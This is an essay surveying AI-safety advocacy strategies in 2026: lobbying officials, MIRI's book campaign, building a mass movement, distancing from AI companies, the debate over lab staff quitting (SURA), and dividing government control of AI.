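Persuasion is slow even when advocates get to meet policymakers. Political scientists have found that ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective methods they have tested, shift people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to only about the 53rd. A minister will probably not change course after one half-hour briefing, so campaigners need to return many times. Repeated briefings may matter most when something goes wrong. After the July attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress who already knew the subject had bills to introduce within days.

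MIRI has made a more dramatic change. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes how people who had treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades turned sharply towards it. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became an instant bestseller. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published a post of the same name listing admirers from the actress Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026, and in February Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

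Yudkowsky's earlier warnings helped to inspire the founders of OpenAI, so he has more reason than most to worry that his book will backfire. Officials who hear that AI will decide the future may want to own it. The book's message is harder to misuse because it says that AI will kill its owner, though some officials will still assume that their own engineers are clever enough to prevent that. So far the campaigns have brought the subject to legislators' attention but have not produced a law that limits how powerful an AI anyone may build.

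### Building a mass movement

Legislators may believe a warning and still have no political reason to act on it. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join forces with other constituencies. Those include people who worry about their jobs, their children, surveillance, or a data centre near their homes. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, cares mainly about extinction but wants to approach the subject by "side roads". Advocates who work this way lose some control over the message.

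This advice depends on the belief that quiet work with officials failed. One EA Forum member draws that lesson from SB 1047, arguing that moderation wins no goodwill because advocates proposed a fairly mild bill and companies fought it anyway. The member reads too much into one veto, since California passed a milder law a year later.

The movement is still small. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. According to the same forum member, just over 1,000 people had pledged to join a march on Washington inspired by MIRI's book. A coalition in Pittsburgh may be a better model. It wants a treaty between the United States and China, and its members include the University of Pittsburgh's Democrats, an effective altruism group and two unions of about 1,000 people each.

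Leicht opposes a popular movement because he expects it to drop extinction in favour of issues that attract more supporters. He thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could lose both. In a 2025 poll, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, which supports part of his argument. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and will ignore anyone who does not have voters behind them.

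The 2026 midterms gave each of them some support. Anger at the industry helped win elections, as McCoy would expect, but most of it concerned data centres and the cost of living. A politician elected to stop a data centre has no particular reason to stop a military AI programme. Local opposition might even push some projects onto federal land, where neighbours have less say.

A movement can also attract people it cannot control. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. He had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Sherman had earlier lost a job at the Center for AI Safety about two weeks after starting, when clips emerged of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he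 regretted the language.

A Transformer article argues that organised politics gives frightened people an alternative to violence, and notes that decades of climate campaigning did not bring a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. That is probably right about most people, but a few attacks would be enough to give governments a reason to put AI laboratories under guard, which would bring the laboratories closer to the security agencies.

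Grace thinks her colleagues exaggerate the danger of involving the public, which some of them imagine as a "wild and crazy god". She argues that too little regulation could do vastly more harm than too much, and that badly designed rules would mostly slow AI by accident. Her argument is a good answer to people who fear clumsy rules, but it is less reassuring to those who fear that an alarmed public will demand protection and that the government will respond by building AI itself.

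### Breaking with AI companies

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), in the magazine AI Frontiers, argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Williams wants humanists to lead instead. His objection to handing over the future is about values as well as money. Dan Hendrycks has argued in the same magazine that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

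The financial ties are easier to document. Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, which is now preparing to go public, so its shareholders, and people hoping for donations from them, could gain a great deal from its success. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, as saying that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect that something had gone wrong.

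A break would help most with credibility. It would weaken the charge that warnings about extinction are a corporate plot, and advocates could ask for rules that hurt Anthropic without raising suspicions about who paid for their advice. Garrison Lovely, also in AI Frontiers, argues that stopping the race to AGI is entirely possible and that business interests are the obstacle. If he is right, a movement that depends on those interests is in a poor position to oppose them.

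But advocates would also lose money and a useful ally. Anthropic backs Public First and has resisted the Pentagon over Claude. If safety-minded donors and employees abandoned the company, it might not do either in the future. The break would probably do more good if advocates stopped taking the companies' money but kept talking to their employees.

### Should laboratory staff quit and raise the alarm?

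At the start of November 2026, Scott Alexander attacked a more demanding version of the same advice, which he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under his definition, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, companies that take misalignment seriously must stop building advanced AI, their employees should quit, and a country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI. Each should act whether or not its rivals do.

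Alexander would prefer a pause that every company and government joins, but he thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to protect a fallback he calls Plan C. Under this plan, the most safety-minded companies would build as long a lead as they could, pause together when AI was about to become truly dangerous, and work on making it safe. They would release it just before less careful rivals caught up. The plan is less likely to work if those companies have already stopped or their most careful employees have left.

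An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what happens without a pause. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and that humanity's chance of a good outcome is 80% with a pause and 50% without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53%. Now suppose that resignations and public warnings raise the chance of a pause to 15% but reduce the chance of a good outcome without one to 45%. The overall chance falls to 0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 45%, or about 50%. On these assumptions, raising the chance of a pause from 10% to 15% is not worth even a two-point fall in the chance of a good outcome without one.

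Mowshowitz agrees that Alexander's strongest point is the need to prepare for a world without a global pause. But he doubts that quitting does the damage Alexander fears, since one departure does a large company very little harm and may make its remaining staff more careful. He also expects reasonable versions of SURA to improve the odds even if no pause comes.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected on moral grounds. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) compares Plan C with the openly nationalist views of an American technology entrepreneur. Buterin found the tone very different but the plan basically the same: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He used Alexander's own essays from the 2010s to argue against him. In them, Alexander had praised methods such as honest debate, which work better for people who are right,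 over methods such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin drew from those essays the general rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that.

This rule is easy to test by applying it to governments. If American officials may race because they trust their own intentions, Chinese officials may do the same, and each side will cite the other as its reason for racing. Plan C uses the same reasoning as an AI Manhattan Project, but with a company in place of the government.

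Alexander replied that he had always preferred a mutual pause, but that failing to get one does not oblige the better side to surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting unilaterally, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace (2026) quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and offers different comparisons. In one, the Mexican government learns that drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow it. A second group is arming itself to overthrow the government first, and promises that it will then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second group or arrest it too.

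The nuclear comparison fails at an important point, because a misaligned superintelligence could do harm once built, whatever its builders intended. A warhead normally does no harm until somebody decides to use it, so a country can keep one safely while it waits for a treaty. A country that stopped building AI alone would therefore remove one source of danger, but not its rival's. The best downloadable Chinese models are about three months behind, so that country would also lose its lead quickly unless Chinese companies slowed down once they had nobody to follow.

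Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its most advanced training runs, move the researchers to alignment and product work, and resume the runs if nobody follows. He also disputes that it would be easier to get companies to make a conditional promise to pause if their rivals pause. To keep that promise, they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' behaviour, which companies tend not to do.

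A government could try something similar by halting large training runs for a fixed period and inviting China to do the same. The government would give up months of its lead instead of all of it. The pause would also have to cover the military's own projects, because exempting them would widen the gap between what the public and the security agencies can use.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic has already tested the strategy in public. On 9 September 2026 Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had left because AI might cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention in the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Earlier resignations over safety had much less effect. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*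 (Lambert, 2026) attributes the difference to the Hugging Face attack and AI's mathematical breakthroughs, which had since made the public more receptive to such warnings.

Within a week of Coxon's post, Trump was calling the danger a hoax. Johnston (2026) writes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups promoted claims that former employees and safety organisations were running a paid influence campaign, and won over several politicians. Johnston accepts that well-funded groups do promote warnings about AI. Coxon's resignation attracted publicity, but the American government's first response was hostile, and it is too early to say whether the attention will lead to a law.

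Mass resignations would carry a risk that a single resignation does not, because if the most cautious people leave, the government will deal with the less cautious people who stay. The Pentagon has already shown that it prefers a supplier that does not argue. Quitting may work best for someone whose departure will make news and whose replacement will be at least as careful.

### Spreading authority within the state

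Leicht thinks governments will take control of advanced AI whatever advocates say, but that the AI safety community can still affect who holds the power. He calls this position "optimistic fatalism". He wants to divide the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outsiders.

Leicht worries most about secrecy. The government already plans to classify its decisions about which models count as dangerous. Once the evidence is secret, intelligence agencies can claim that only they know enough to decide, and nobody outside can check. He therefore wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, including those who work where AI companies and the military overlap. He also likes the idea of an investigator who could demand documents after an accident but not regulate, though he would prefer independent organisations to have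 the power to demand documents.

He wants Congress to pass a modest law quickly, preferably the FRONTIER Act, even if a better one might be possible later. Laws written in a panic often give the president more power. His example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks. He hoped Congress would act before the midterms delayed everything, but it seemed deadlocked by September.

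Leicht sees possible allies among both people who fear AI and people who want faster progress. The first group expects security agencies to sacrifice safety so they can deploy AI, and the second expects them to keep it from everyone else. The White House has also been exploring a body through which the industry would regulate itself. Advocates of downloadable models could help by finding ways to remove dangerous abilities so thoroughly that users cannot train them back in.

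These proposals fit the record of 2026 better than any plan that assumes officials will leave AI alone. They could backfire if a hurried law permanently authorized arrangements that officials had improvised, such as the NSA's role in choosing which models to examine. They also address who controls AI more than whether anyone can control it. Having five agencies use the same poor test for misalignment is not much safer than having one use it, although with five, someone is more likely to notice that the test is poor.

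Writing in AI Frontiers, Yonathan Arbel has proposed a simpler division of power. He thinks nationalising AI would do more harm than good, so he would instead give the government narrower powers, including taxation and the right to pause AI. The export controls of June 2026 were already a crude version of the power to pause. Much would depend on who could order a pause and who could overrule them.

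### Improving institutions in general

Landau-Taylor draws the most sceptical lesson, which is that people should make institutions more competent in general instead of telling them about superintelligence.

This advice can also backfire, because a competent government is better at building weapons. Landau-Taylor uses Eisenhower's government as an example of greater competence, and under Eisenhower the American nuclear arsenal grew from roughly 1,000 warheads to around 20,000. Competence helps only if the people in charge have the right goals, and someone has to explain the danger to them.

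In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo makes a narrower proposal that advocates could adopt at once. He asks people who campaign for a pause to consider how they affect their own community's culture and reasoning. He grants that climate activists succeeded in winning money for renewable energy, but he thinks alignment research is harder to speed up because progress is harder to measure and money is less of a constraint. A campaign could therefore do more harm than good if it wins funding but makes its members worse at thinking.

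That concern applies directly to lobbying, if Habryka is right that advocates who moved to Washington picked up the hawkish views on China common there. Advocates could make such changes in their views easier to notice by recording what they tell officials and publishing it when they can.
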